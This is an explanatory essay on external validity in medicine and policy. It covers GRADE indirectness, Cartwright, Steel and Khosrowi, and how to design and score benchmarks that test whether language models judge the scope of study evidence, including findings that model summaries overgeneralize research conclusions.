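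If the panel asked instead whether six months of dulaglutide lowers blood sugar more than placebo does in a boy at the 84th percentile, the same trial would not need to be rated down for indirectness. Whether a study is direct evidence depends on the question. In a trial of bowel cancer screening among more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, an invitation to have a colonoscopy reduced the risk of cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. That result is direct evidence for a health ministry deciding whether to send invitations, but indirect evidence for a patient deciding whether to have the test, because many of those invited never came, including two thirds of those in Poland. An analysis of the Norwegian data estimated that having the test would reduce the risk by 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000. This estimate fits the patient's question better but is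 more open to bias, since people who accept an invitation may differ from those who don't.

### Why a difference is not enough

Patients in a trial nearly always differ a little from the target population in age or in their other illnesses. Guyatt and colleagues advise against lowering the rating of the evidence for such differences alone, because these differences seldom change a treatment's relative effect. A panel that ignores this advice may conclude that there is "no evidence" about a treatment for children when there are good trials in adults.

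Indirect evidence can be more trustworthy than direct evidence. Patients on dialysis who need a new heart valve can have a mechanical one, which requires long-term anticoagulant drugs, or one made from animal tissue, which does not. Studies comparing the two valves in these patients gave only very low certainty about bleeding, so reviewers turned to five randomized trials comparing the anticoagulant warfarin with placebo in other kinds of patients. Bleeding was about three times as frequent on warfarin (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.1). The reviewers lowered their certainty rating because the patients differed, but they still had moderate certainty that mechanical valves would cause more bleeding.

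On the other hand, a single difference can be decisive. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19. The omicron variant, which later became dominant, had a different spike protein, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralized it much less well. Nobody had tested the drugs in patients with omicron, but a World Health Organization panel still recommended strongly against them, because it knew how the antibodies worked and what had changed.

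If the studies include both young and old patients, reviewers can check whether the effect differs by age, and GRADE treats any difference as inconsistency. If all the patients were young, reviewers have to reason from biology or similar diseases, which Guyatt and colleagues call less secure.

### How this compares with a selection diagram

Deciding that a difference doesn't matter is much like leaving an S node off the outcome in a selection diagram, since both are assumptions that the data usually can't confirm. But an analyst who omits an S node has to defend the omission, whereas a GRADE reviewer assumes that a difference doesn't matter unless there is reason to think the effect would change. For drugs, the reviewer's default is reasonable because true differences in relative effect between such groups are uncommon.

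A transport formula gives a new estimate for the target, while a lower GRADE rating only reduces confidence in the existing estimate. GRADE users do adjust for baseline risk by applying the relative effect to the risk in the target, which would give the right answer for the heart-attack drug.

Reviewers can sometimes reach an answer that they couldn't get from a diagram alone. Suppose an antibiotic causes a rash in one person in ten, whatever else they are exposed to. In a trial, 1% of people on placebo get a rash from other causes. On the antibiotic, 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.1% avoid a rash, so 10.9% get one. In the target population, an unknown plant gives 20% of untreated people a rash. The analyst has to point an S node at the outcome, and no transport formula exists because nobody has measured exposure to the plant. But a doctor who knows how the allergy works can calculate that 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%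 of the target population would avoid a rash on the antibiotic and 28% would get one.

This works because the drug multiplies the chance of *avoiding* a rash by 0.9 in both places. The risk ratio for getting a rash is 10.9 in the trial but 1.4 in the target. A reviewer who applied the trial's risk ratio to the target would predict that 218% of people there would get a rash. General experience that relative effects are stable therefore can't replace knowledge of how a treatment works.

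### Cartwright on what makes a treatment work here

Outside medicine, the assumption that relative effects are stable is harder to defend. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2011) distinguishes the claim that a treatment works somewhere, which a good trial can establish, from the claim that it will work for us, which is what a decision-maker needs. One way to get from the first claim to the second is to generalize from many cases, as someone who has seen many white swans expects the next one to be white. Cartwright argues that this inference requires a large and varied set of trials, a reason to think that results of this kind carry over, and an account of how far they do. One good experiment on the electron's charge is enough for all electrons, but causal effects are less dependable because many of them come from complex interactions among whatever factors happen to be present.

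Support factors are the conditions a treatment needs in order to work. In Kenya, one support factor for contract teachers may have been a credible threat that the school would not renew their contracts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tutoring program raises scores by 10 points for pupils who have a quiet place to study and does nothing for the others. A trial in a district where 60% of pupils have such a place would find an average gain of 6 points. In a district where only 10% do, the average gain would be 1 point. The first district's average doesn't show that the gain depends on having a quiet place to study, because a program that raised every pupil's score by 6 points would produce the same average. To predict its own gain, a school board in the second district would have to learn that quiet matters and how many of its pupils have it.

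In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright directs this argument at development economics, where a growing movement wants to base predictions on randomized trials. The argument has also influenced British policy. According to LSE's *Evidence based politics*, a working party on psychological therapies endorsed Cartwright's view that relying too heavily on trials would distort guidelines. The working party wanted more studies of how treatments work and of what supports or hinders them in different contexts.

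GRADE partly meets Cartwright's demand in the case of drugs, because the finding that relative effects seldom vary with age or other illnesses describes how far such results carry over. Bold and colleagues' experiment gives much less reason for confidence about school programs, since the same contract may have had different effects under two employers in one country. But Cartwright's demand can also be taken too far, because the list of possible support factors has no natural end, and someone who insisted on checking all of them would never use a trial's result.

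### Steel's circle

To apply a study's result to a target population, a researcher has to know that the target is similar to the study population in the ways that matter. But if she learns enough about the target to be sure, she may already be able to work out the effect there without the study. For example, a hospital that had already measured how spironolactone affected its own patients would have little use for RALES. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who discusses this problem in the book *Across the Boundaries*, calls it the extrapolator's circle. As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Steel asks when a causal claim can still carry over between populations that probably differ in ways that affect the causal relationship.

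Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the study population, then compares the target only at the steps where an important difference is likely. Suppose the liver-damaging chemical from the mouse experiment does harm only after an enzyme turns it into a toxic product. If toxicologists have good reason to think that human and mouse liver cells respond to this product in the same way, but that the enzyme may differ, they can measure the product in the blood of workers already exposed to low doses, without giving anyone enough of the chemical to damage their liver. This measurement also covers earlier steps, because people who absorbed less of the chemical would have less of the product in their blood. The toxicologists still need the mouse study to show how much damage a given amount of the product does.

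In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi doubts that this helps much in economics and public policy. Khosrowi distinguishes attributive extrapolation, judging whether a suspected cause produced an effect already observed, from predictive extrapolation, judging what a new intervention would do. Policymakers usually need the second kind. The toxicologists could study workers who had already been exposed, but a district that has never hired contract teachers has no process to trace. Khosrowi suggests that economists may need qualitative evidence, which here might include interviews with head teachers about whether they would really let a contract lapse.

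### Do formal methods already answer these worries?

In *External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?*, Marcellesi argues that for predictive inferences we already know the conditions under which a result carries over. If so, some of these inferences are deductive: the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Marcellesi adds that Steel was wrong to require that an account of such inferences break the circle.

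The age example supports this reply, because the analyst needed only the ages of the people in the target, and nobody could calculate a drug's effect from those alone. Formal methods can also represent support factors. Once someone has identified a quiet place to study as an effect modifier, reweighting the tutoring trial gives the correct gain of 1 point.

But the formula for age is valid only if people of the same age respond alike in both populations, and the analyst needs some way to know this. Khosrowi argues that the strategies proposed for extrapolation require so much knowledge about the target that the effect could be found from the target alone. That would be true if only a trial in the target could justify leaving out an S node, but other knowledge is often enough. Doctors know from physiology how spironolactone makes the body retain potassium, and they don't have to rediscover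 it in each hospital. There is no comparable body of knowledge about how teachers respond to contracts, so the objection is much stronger in that case.

*What's successful extrapolation*, a later paper by Khosrowi, refines Steel's circle into the "extrapolator's bind", the concern that extra information about the target may displace the study's evidence instead of making it relevant. The age example avoids this problem because without the trial there would be no effects to reweight.

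Much of the remaining disagreement is about emphasis. Pearl and Bareinboim work out what follows from a given diagram, while Cartwright and Khosrowi focus mainly on how anyone can know what should be in it.

### Automated GRADE ratings

Professional reviewers take a median of about 30 minutes to rate the evidence for one outcome, according to earlier research cited by Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (2023). To speed this up, they built EvidenceGRADEr, a neural network that predates today's chatbots. They trained it to predict both the overall rating and the reasons for lowering it, using 13,440 bodies of evidence from the summary tables of 2,252 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews.

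The table shows the tool's results for each reason. The F1 score, where 1 is perfect, combines the share of true cases the tool finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Reason for lowering the rating | Cases in the data | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 7,969 | 0.78 |
| Imprecision | 7,377 | 0.75 |
| Inconsistency | 2,208 | 0.31 |
| Indirectness | 1,388 | 0.41 |
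| Publication bias | 667 | 0.39 |

The tool did better on indirectness than random guessing, which would score 0.17. A version that predicted all five reasons together reached 0.47. Šuster and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the shortage of examples, but the tool scored lower on inconsistency than on indirectness even though inconsistency was more common, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation.

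Even 0.41 may overstate how well the tool could judge scope, because its inputs included the reviews' abstracts and conclusions, which may have mentioned the mismatch. Without any text, the score for indirectness fell to 0.24. Cochrane reviews are also a limited source of examples. Guyatt and colleagues note that indirectness is seldom a major concern in stand-alone reviews, because reviewers choose studies that fit the question. Guideline panels meet difficult cases more often because they have to answer whatever question doctors are facing.

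*Toward automating GRADE classification* (Oliveira dos Santos, Belo and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool called URSE on 115 Cochrane reviews. Its overall ratings matched the human ones in 63.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, so chance alone would have produced about 34% agreement here. The abstract reports accuracy on four components: the number of participants, risk of bias, variation between studies, and the quality of the review's own methods. None of these measures indirectness, and the researchers say the tool uses an "adaptation" of GRADE, so it probably doesn't score indirectness at all. High overall agreement could then mean only that indirectness rarely decided the rating in those reviews. The researchers advise against full automation because GRADE depends on judgment and context.

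Other tools leave this judgment to people. In *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, two reviewers independently rated each study's indirectness and settled their disagreements, and software then applied decision rules to their ratings.

More recent systems get the rating directly from a language model. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system for psychiatric brain-imaging research, prompts a model to label a study's indirectness low, moderate or high. The prompt supplies the study's background, data, methods, results and clinical application, but no target population or comparison. The model therefore has to infer the question the study is supposed to answer, which GRADE reviewers write down first.

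The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the system, is developing its own tool, GRADErater. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues report in *AI-enabled GRADE* (2026) that it has decision rules for every domain and keeps humans in charge. They are still evaluating the first version and plan to add generative AI later. Guyatt argues in *GRADE Meets AI* (2026) that AI can't yet replace the judgment GRADE requires. Reviewers using such a tool still have to specify the question and many other inputs, and Guyatt wants the AI to justify its key decisions so that a person can check them.

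*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports a larger test of language models, though not one about indirectness. The study gave 22 open-weight models single sentences stating clinical claims and asked them to grade the evidence on a four-level scale. The models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and the largest included Llama 3.3 70B, now two years old. Their stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical classifier using the models' internal activations did better. Given a claim with a particular grade and one without it, the classifier ranked them correctly about 72% of the time. But it relied largely on wording, and what it learned did not transfer to other topics or grading systems.

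The models also saw only the claim, not the study behind it. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's risk-of-bias score ranked among the others in the database. An experienced reviewer would struggle to guess that ranking from one sentence. The result is a good reason to distrust a grade that one of these models gives when it sees only the claim, but it doesn't show how well a model would compare a trial with a stated target.

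Testing that would require reliable human ratings, which are hardest to get for indirectness. Šuster and colleagues cite a study in which assessing indirectness required more judgment than assessing any other domain. A University of Porto project aims to develop INDIRECT, an instrument for scoring individual trials. The project plans to have independent raters apply it to 400 to 600 trials from Cochrane reviews, which would show how often they agree. If agreement is good, the ratings would give developers better training data than the footnotes of old reviews. The raters could still be wrong about which effects carry over, because they could all share the same mistaken belief about how a treatment works.

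## Building a test with known right answers

A simulated study removes the need for expert raters. A researcher who writes a program to generate patients and their outcomes knows exactly how the treatment affects each patient, so she can calculate its effect in any target population she generates. If she describes the study in words and asks a language model what it shows about the target population, she can compare the model's answer with the right one.

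### Four verdicts

The theory of transportability, together with GRADE's practice of lowering certainty, suggests four possible answers.

| Verdict | When it is correct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The finding holds unchanged | No difference between the populations changes the result | New Yorkers learn a language skill earlier than people in Los Angeles, but the mix of ages is the same |
| The finding holds after a stated adjustment, with stated data | The study and the target's data together give one answer | A trial reports results by age, and the target has more old people |
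| The finding gives only a range, or supports a conclusion with lower confidence | Several answers remain, but they favor the same decision | A trial enrolled nobody over 75, but the benefit to everyone else outweighs any plausible harm to them |
| This evidence does not settle the question | The remaining answers favor different decisions | A drug could help, harm or do nothing in the target |

The border between the last two verdicts depends on the decision being made. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* defines partial transportability so broadly that even a range from 1% to 99% would qualify. A test of practical judgment needs a stricter rule, and the simplest way to set one is to state the decision in the question. Under the formal definition, the verdict also depends on which experiments exist, and these can come from several study populations. Each test item therefore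 has to list all the available evidence, because one more trial can turn a range into a single answer.

A full answer also names the difference that matters and the data that would help. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) labels evidence "Unresolved" if it addresses the question but is too weak to answer it, and "Wrong Target" if it addresses a different question. If a trial of 20 patients leaves a drug's effect unresolved, enrolling 2,000 would help, but if the trial tested the wrong dose, adding 2,000 patients on that dose would not.

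### A recipe for test items

The following recipe is a construction from the theory, not an existing benchmark, although several benchmarks use parts of it.

1. Write a causal model of the study population, with every rule and probability filled in.
2. Copy the model and change one mechanism to create the target population.
3. Simulate a trial in the study population and ordinary records in both populations.
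4. Calculate the true effect in the target by setting the treatment in the target's model.
5. Decide which facts the description will include, and work out which verdict those facts support.
6. Describe the study and the target in words, and ask what the study shows about the target.

The fifth step is necessary because the true effect alone is not enough to grade an answer. A fully specified model always has one true effect, but a reader of the description knows less than the person who wrote the model. If a second target model fits everything in the description but has a different effect, the evidence does not determine the answer. A language model that states the simulated effect anyway has made a lucky guess and should get no credit.

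The best-known benchmark that uses part of this method is CLadder. Its designers started with a collection of causal diagrams and computed the answers with a program that applies the rules of causal inference. They then translated the questions into ordinary language, producing about 10,000 items, according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). CLadder includes questions about average treatment effects and counterfactuals, but none about whether a result carries over to a second population.

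### One fact, two verdicts

Here is an item built with the recipe, using invented numbers:

> Researchers tested a reading program in Eastfield's schools, assigning pupils to it at random. It raised scores by 8 points among pupils from low-income homes and by 2 points among the others. In Eastfield, 40% of pupils come from low-income homes, so the average gain was 4.4 points. Westbrook will adopt the program for all its pupils if they would gain at least 4 points on average. Pupils with the same household income would gain equally in both towns, but nobody has recorded household incomes in Westbrook. Only low-income families can register for free school meals, and in Eastfield half of them do. The share of pupils registered is 20% in Eastfield and 40% in Westbrook. **Westbrook registers every low-income family automatically.** What does the trial show about the average gain in Westbrook?

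The finding still holds. If every low-income family in Westbrook is on the register, 40% of its pupils come from low-income homes, the same share as in Eastfield, and the average gain is again 4.4 points. Westbrook has twice as many registered pupils, but this is irrelevant.

The matched item replaces the sentence in bold with "In Westbrook, as in Eastfield, half of low-income families register." The 40% of pupils on the register are then half of the low-income pupils, so low-income pupils make up 80% of the total. The finding holds after an adjustment for income, and the average gain is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 points. In the simulation, automatic registration produces the 40% by changing the rule for who registers, while the matched item produces it by changing the distribution of incomes.

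The pair reveals three bad habits. A model that ignores every difference will answer 4.4 both times. A model that adjusts for every visible difference will reweight the results by registration. In Eastfield, registered pupils gain 8 points and unregistered pupils gain 3.5 on average, because a quarter of the unregistered pupils are poor. The reweighted figure is therefore 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 5.3 points, which is wrong in both versions. A model that always warns about generalizing will give the same warning both times.

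Deleting the bold sentence produces the third verdict. At least 40% of Westbrook's pupils, and possibly all of them, come from low-income homes, so the average gain is between 4.4 and 8 points. That is enough for Westbrook to adopt the program. If the town required a gain of 6 points, the evidence would no longer be enough to decide, and a survey of household incomes would help.

Suppose instead that Westbrook would teach the program by video, which nobody has tried, and that the item no longer includes a guarantee of equal gains. Then the trial doesn't settle the question at either threshold. A small trial of the video version would help, but more data on incomes would not.

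The arithmetic is easy for a current model, but choosing the right calculation is harder. A test designer can make that choice more difficult by hiding the decisive sentence in a long report or by adding more irrelevant differences.

### Scoring both kinds of error

Suppose a test has 100 questions about whether a finding generalizes, and it does in half of them. A model that answers every question with "this may not generalize" gets 50 right without judging scope at all, and so does a model that always extends the finding. Because these models have the same overall accuracy, a test should report separately how often a model accepts valid extensions and how often it rejects invalid ones.

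*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) scores models separately on valid and invalid claims in a related task, judging whether a study justifies a causal claim. On a balanced set of 100 claims, Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. Its overall accuracy of 68% doesn't show that its problem was excessive skepticism. GPT-5.2 rejected every invalid claim and accepted 90% of the valid ones. With only about 50 valid claims, the 95% interval around Haiku's 40% runs from roughly 28% to 54%.

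Matched pairs penalize blanket answers more heavily if a model must get both items right to earn credit. A model that guesses randomly between two verdicts gets, on average, half of the single items right but only a quarter of the pairs, and a model that always warns gets no pairs right.

Kong and Li use 49 pairs of questions. Each pair repeats the same evidence word for word and changes only the question. In one pair, two groups of schools had followed similar trends in sixth-grade math before a program began. This supports using one group as a comparison for the other in sixth-grade math, but not in ninth-grade math. Two human reviewers, working separately, chose the same label for 95 of the 98 questions.

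Kong and Li tested three small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations got 18 to 21 pairs right. For one model, they also checked the answers it rated most likely, which were right for both questions in only four pairs. That model's activations therefore contained information that its top-rated answers did not reflect. Kong and Li did not test the models' written answers.

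Scoring the reasons separately from the verdict is also useful. In CausalT5k, a refusal to endorse a claim gets credit only if it names the flaw and the missing information, so "more research is needed" gets none. In one item, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience. A good answer names the missing information, which is how golfers of equal skill score with different balls.

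On 1,000 other items, five models from 2025 or earlier identified the flaw 77% to 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they identified it and still gave the wrong final answer. A model would make the same mistake on the reading item if it pointed out that Westbrook's pupils are poorer and then predicted a gain of 4.4 points.

A model can give a wrong estimate because of a flawed research design or an arithmetic error. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) distinguishes the two by grading the model's research design separately from its numerical estimate, on 174 questions about real datasets.

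### When the question doesn't mention scope

All of these items are direct questions about what the evidence supports. In practice, a user is more likely to ask for a plan or a summary, and the model has to identify the limits of the evidence without being asked.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) measured how much this matters for a related skill, recognizing that a correlation may not be causal. It tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on six business scenarios, such as a 15% average fall in labor costs at firms that had adopted AI. When the prompt asked the models to examine the data from a causal perspective, 92% to 100% of their answers named a specific problem, such as differences between firms that adopt AI and those that don't. When the prompt asked for management advice based on the same data, only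 7% to 18% of the answers did.

Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, where the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, the user wanted help with a proposal or plan, and only 1 answer in 200 named a specific problem. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice from the perspective of causal relationships, and 73% to 100% of the new answers named one. The models could evidently recognize the problems but seldom raised them unprompted.

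All six scenarios called for caution, so a model that attached a detailed warning to everything would have scored perfectly. Claude Opus 4.7 also graded all the answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of its grades and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for business advice that Opus itself had written. Even so, grading errors at that rate are too few to explain the drop.

The reading items could also test unprompted reasoning about scope in both directions. The prompt would ask for a one-page plan for introducing the program in Westbrook, including the expected gain, rather than asking what the trial shows. The correct gain is 4.4 in one version and 6.8 in the other, which a simple program can check. The test should also record whether the plan for the town with automatic registration includes a needless warning about the number of registered pupils.

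### Shortcuts and memorized studies

A model may find the right answer without using the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and trained a random forest, a simple kind of classifier, on superficial features of the text. The classifier answered 87% correctly, about as well as current language models. A model can answer many questions about average effects by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease".

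Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that the correct reasoning requires. Removing the causal diagram and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of it in their training data. The models may instead have filled the gaps with sensible guesses, for example that there are no hidden causes. In either case, a high score on CLadder doesn't show that a model used the diagram.

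They suggest keeping the generator secret, or at least comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the same kind of items. As a further check, the designer can delete the decisive sentence from the reading item, which changes the right answer to a range. A model that still gives a single figure isn't using that sentence. The designer should also write items in which automatic registration does matter, so that a model can't learn to associate the word "automatically" with "holds unchanged".

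Another check is to change a task's story while keeping its numbers. When *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, did this, most answers stayed the same. In one set of predictions, though, a new story made a model's stated probabilities much less accurate without changing how well it ranked the cases.

When test items are based on real studies, the model's training data may also include what happened next. A model trained on the Ontario data can answer that patients on spironolactone need blood tests without reasoning about scope. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people in experiments, explains that if a model was trained on some of the scenarios in a test, its accuracy on the test is not an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on new ones. Test designers can use studies published after the model's training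 data ends, or change a detail so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. For example, they can describe a hospital that selects patients and tests their blood exactly as RALES did.

### What a score can show

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it claims to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough, since pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.52).

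Uncertainty estimates matter even for a fairly large test. If a model gets 60 of 100 matched pairs right, the 95% interval runs from about 50 to 69, so a model that gets 55 right may be just as good.

The main threat to the construct validity of simulated items is that they supply the assumptions. The reading item includes the assumption that pupils with the same income would gain equally in both towns, which no real trial report could guarantee. A perfect score would show that a model can work out what follows from a diagram, but not that it can judge what a diagram should include. An item could omit the assumption and require the model to judge whether such an assumption is plausible, but then the answer key would depend on experts again.

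Psychologists call it construct underrepresentation when a test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that researchers should first specify how an ability relates to simpler tasks and to other abilities, and then check whether scores follow that pattern. A model that reasons well about scope should do well on the simulated items, include the dose and duration when it summarizes a trial, and agree with experts about indirectness. If scores on the simulated items don't predict performance on the other two tasks, they probably measure something narrower, such as skill with percentages.

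Bean and colleagues recommend testing such background skills separately. Here, a test could give the model the income shares and the gains and ask only for the average. They also warn that exams written for people without calculators use convenient numbers, so a model that does well on them may not do well with awkward numbers. The reading item has the same weakness.

Free-text answers need a grader, and if the grader is a language model, its errors distort the score. Suppose it flags 60% of a model's answers as overgeneralizations. A comparison with human ratings shows that it catches 90% of real overgeneralizations but also flags 20% of acceptable answers. If t is the true share, then

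0.60 = 0.90t + 0.20(1 − t)

so t is about 57%. This correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model. If it is more lenient toward models from its own family, applying one correction to all of them will favor that family.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a Bayesian version of this correction in *Frontier Lag*, a study of research papers that tested language models. They had a language model classify about 18,600 abstracts and used 231 papers that people had coded to estimate how often it made mistakes. The human coding was not entirely independent of AI, because a language model helped settle disagreements between the two coders.

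### How far a test result applies

In that study, Gringras and Salahshoor examined whether researchers drew conclusions about the models they had tested or about AI in general. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) generalized to AI as a class. Without the correction for classification errors, the odds that an abstract did so rose by about 23% a year. In their hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools and conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis.

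Such conclusions can be true, and the study did not check whether they were. One success shows that some language model can do a task. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, accept even a closed commercial model for this kind of existence proof. But a failure by one small model is weak evidence about what better models can do.

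The papers also tended to test models that were behind the best available. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of model capability, more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers didn't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that give dates may also be more rigorous in other ways, so the difference doesn't show that the estimated dates are wrong.

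*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists prompts, tasks, model families and model versions as dimensions of external validity for a language-model test. Families differ in their training data and methods, and any of these differences could be an effect modifier. Okumura's result covers models from three companies, so it is better evidence about a fourth company's model than thousands of answers from a single model would be.

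A benchmark's tasks are also a sample from a larger set. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) presents a way to estimate how many tasks a benchmark needs before its ranking of models is likely to hold on new tasks.

Scale matters most for results about training, because researchers often try a method on small models first. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, express the effect of a change in training as

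τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where a is the change, y is the outcome, ∅ means no change, and ψ is the training recipe, which includes the model's size. External validity concerns the gap between τ for the recipe that researchers tested and τ for the one they care about. If training on matched items raises a small model's score by 20 points, a large model that already gets nearly everything right has little to gain.

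König and colleagues describe developers who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions often fail when the mix of training data changes. As with an untested dose, experiments within the tested range can't show that the trend continues beyond it, so someone has to test a larger model.

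Model versions are a problem because a company can update a model without changing its name, or withdraw it so that nobody can repeat the test. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that findings reliably apply only to the versions and runs that researchers tested. That is a useful warning but too strict as a general rule, since by the same standard RALES's findings would apply only to its own participants.

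For trials of people working with AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state which users, tasks, settings and AI system its findings cover, and what further evidence would extend them.

The same four verdicts could be used to judge whether Okumura's finding holds for a newer model. The pattern appeared in all four models, which makes it plausible in their successors, but developers may have changed how they train models to give advice. The finding therefore carries over with lower confidence. Collecting data to check it would be much easier than running another drug trial, because anyone with access to the new model can run the same prompts in an afternoon.

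## Whether model summaries keep the limits of a study

Peters and Chin-Yee, whose tests produced the sentence about dulaglutide, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models to measure how often the models left out a study's limits. They began with four models in January 2024 and added six newer ones in March 2025. Companies have since replaced all ten, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

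The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from general medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from journals that cover many fields, such as *Nature*. Some models also summarized 100 full medical articles. Two researchers checked every text for three features. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it had any of them and "restricted" if it had none.

| Feature | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
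| A generic | Disinformation had harmful effects on participants' beliefs about climate change | Disinformation undermines people's beliefs about climate change |
| Present tense | Among women who had had gestational diabetes, each extra healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | For these women, each extra healthy choice lowers the risk |
| A recommendation | The findings have implications for government communicators | Communicators should consider more formal designs |

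A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). The coding is reliable but narrow. It has no category for turning an association into a cause, as the second summary does, although that is arguably worse than changing the tense. It also doesn't count a missing dose or comparison as an error if the sentence stays in the past tense and refers only to the participants.

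### How often the models broadened a claim

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries had one. The simple prompt asked only for a summary, while the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
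| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |

Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the original 20 to get a rate of overgeneralization. That rate ranged from 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, depending on the prompt.

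Summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalized. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts contained, and only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee list among the six models that overgeneralized. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they set for this analysis. The evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet overgeneralized less than ChatGPT-4.5 is therefore very weak, although both clearly did better than LLaMA 3.3 70B.

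The models also made the opposite error, turning a generalized conclusion into a restricted one. Peters and Chin-Yee report that this was much rarer, with at most seven cases per 100 medical abstracts for the newer models. But only 20 of these abstracts had a generalized conclusion that a model could narrow, while 80 had a restricted one that it could broaden. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 71 of the 80 (89%) and narrowed 2 of the 20 (10%), a strong bias toward broadening. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of the 80 (18%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 (15%), which shows no clear bias. Separate scores for the two errors would have shown this difference between the models.

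Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the 100 full articles with their summaries in NEJM Journal Watch, where experts summarize new medical research for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models.

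The odds of a generalized conclusion are the number of summaries with one divided by the number without one, so an odds ratio of 4.85 doesn't mean that the models generalized five times as often. On the medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 70B produced 89 generalized conclusions, compared with 20 in the originals. That is about 4.5 times as many, but the odds ratio was (89/11) / (20/80), or about 32.

### Prompts and temperature

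Asking the models for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26) across the models. DeepSeek's generalized conclusions rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. A third prompt, which told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, had no significant effect overall, but DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 68 and LLaMA 3.3 70B's fell to 76.

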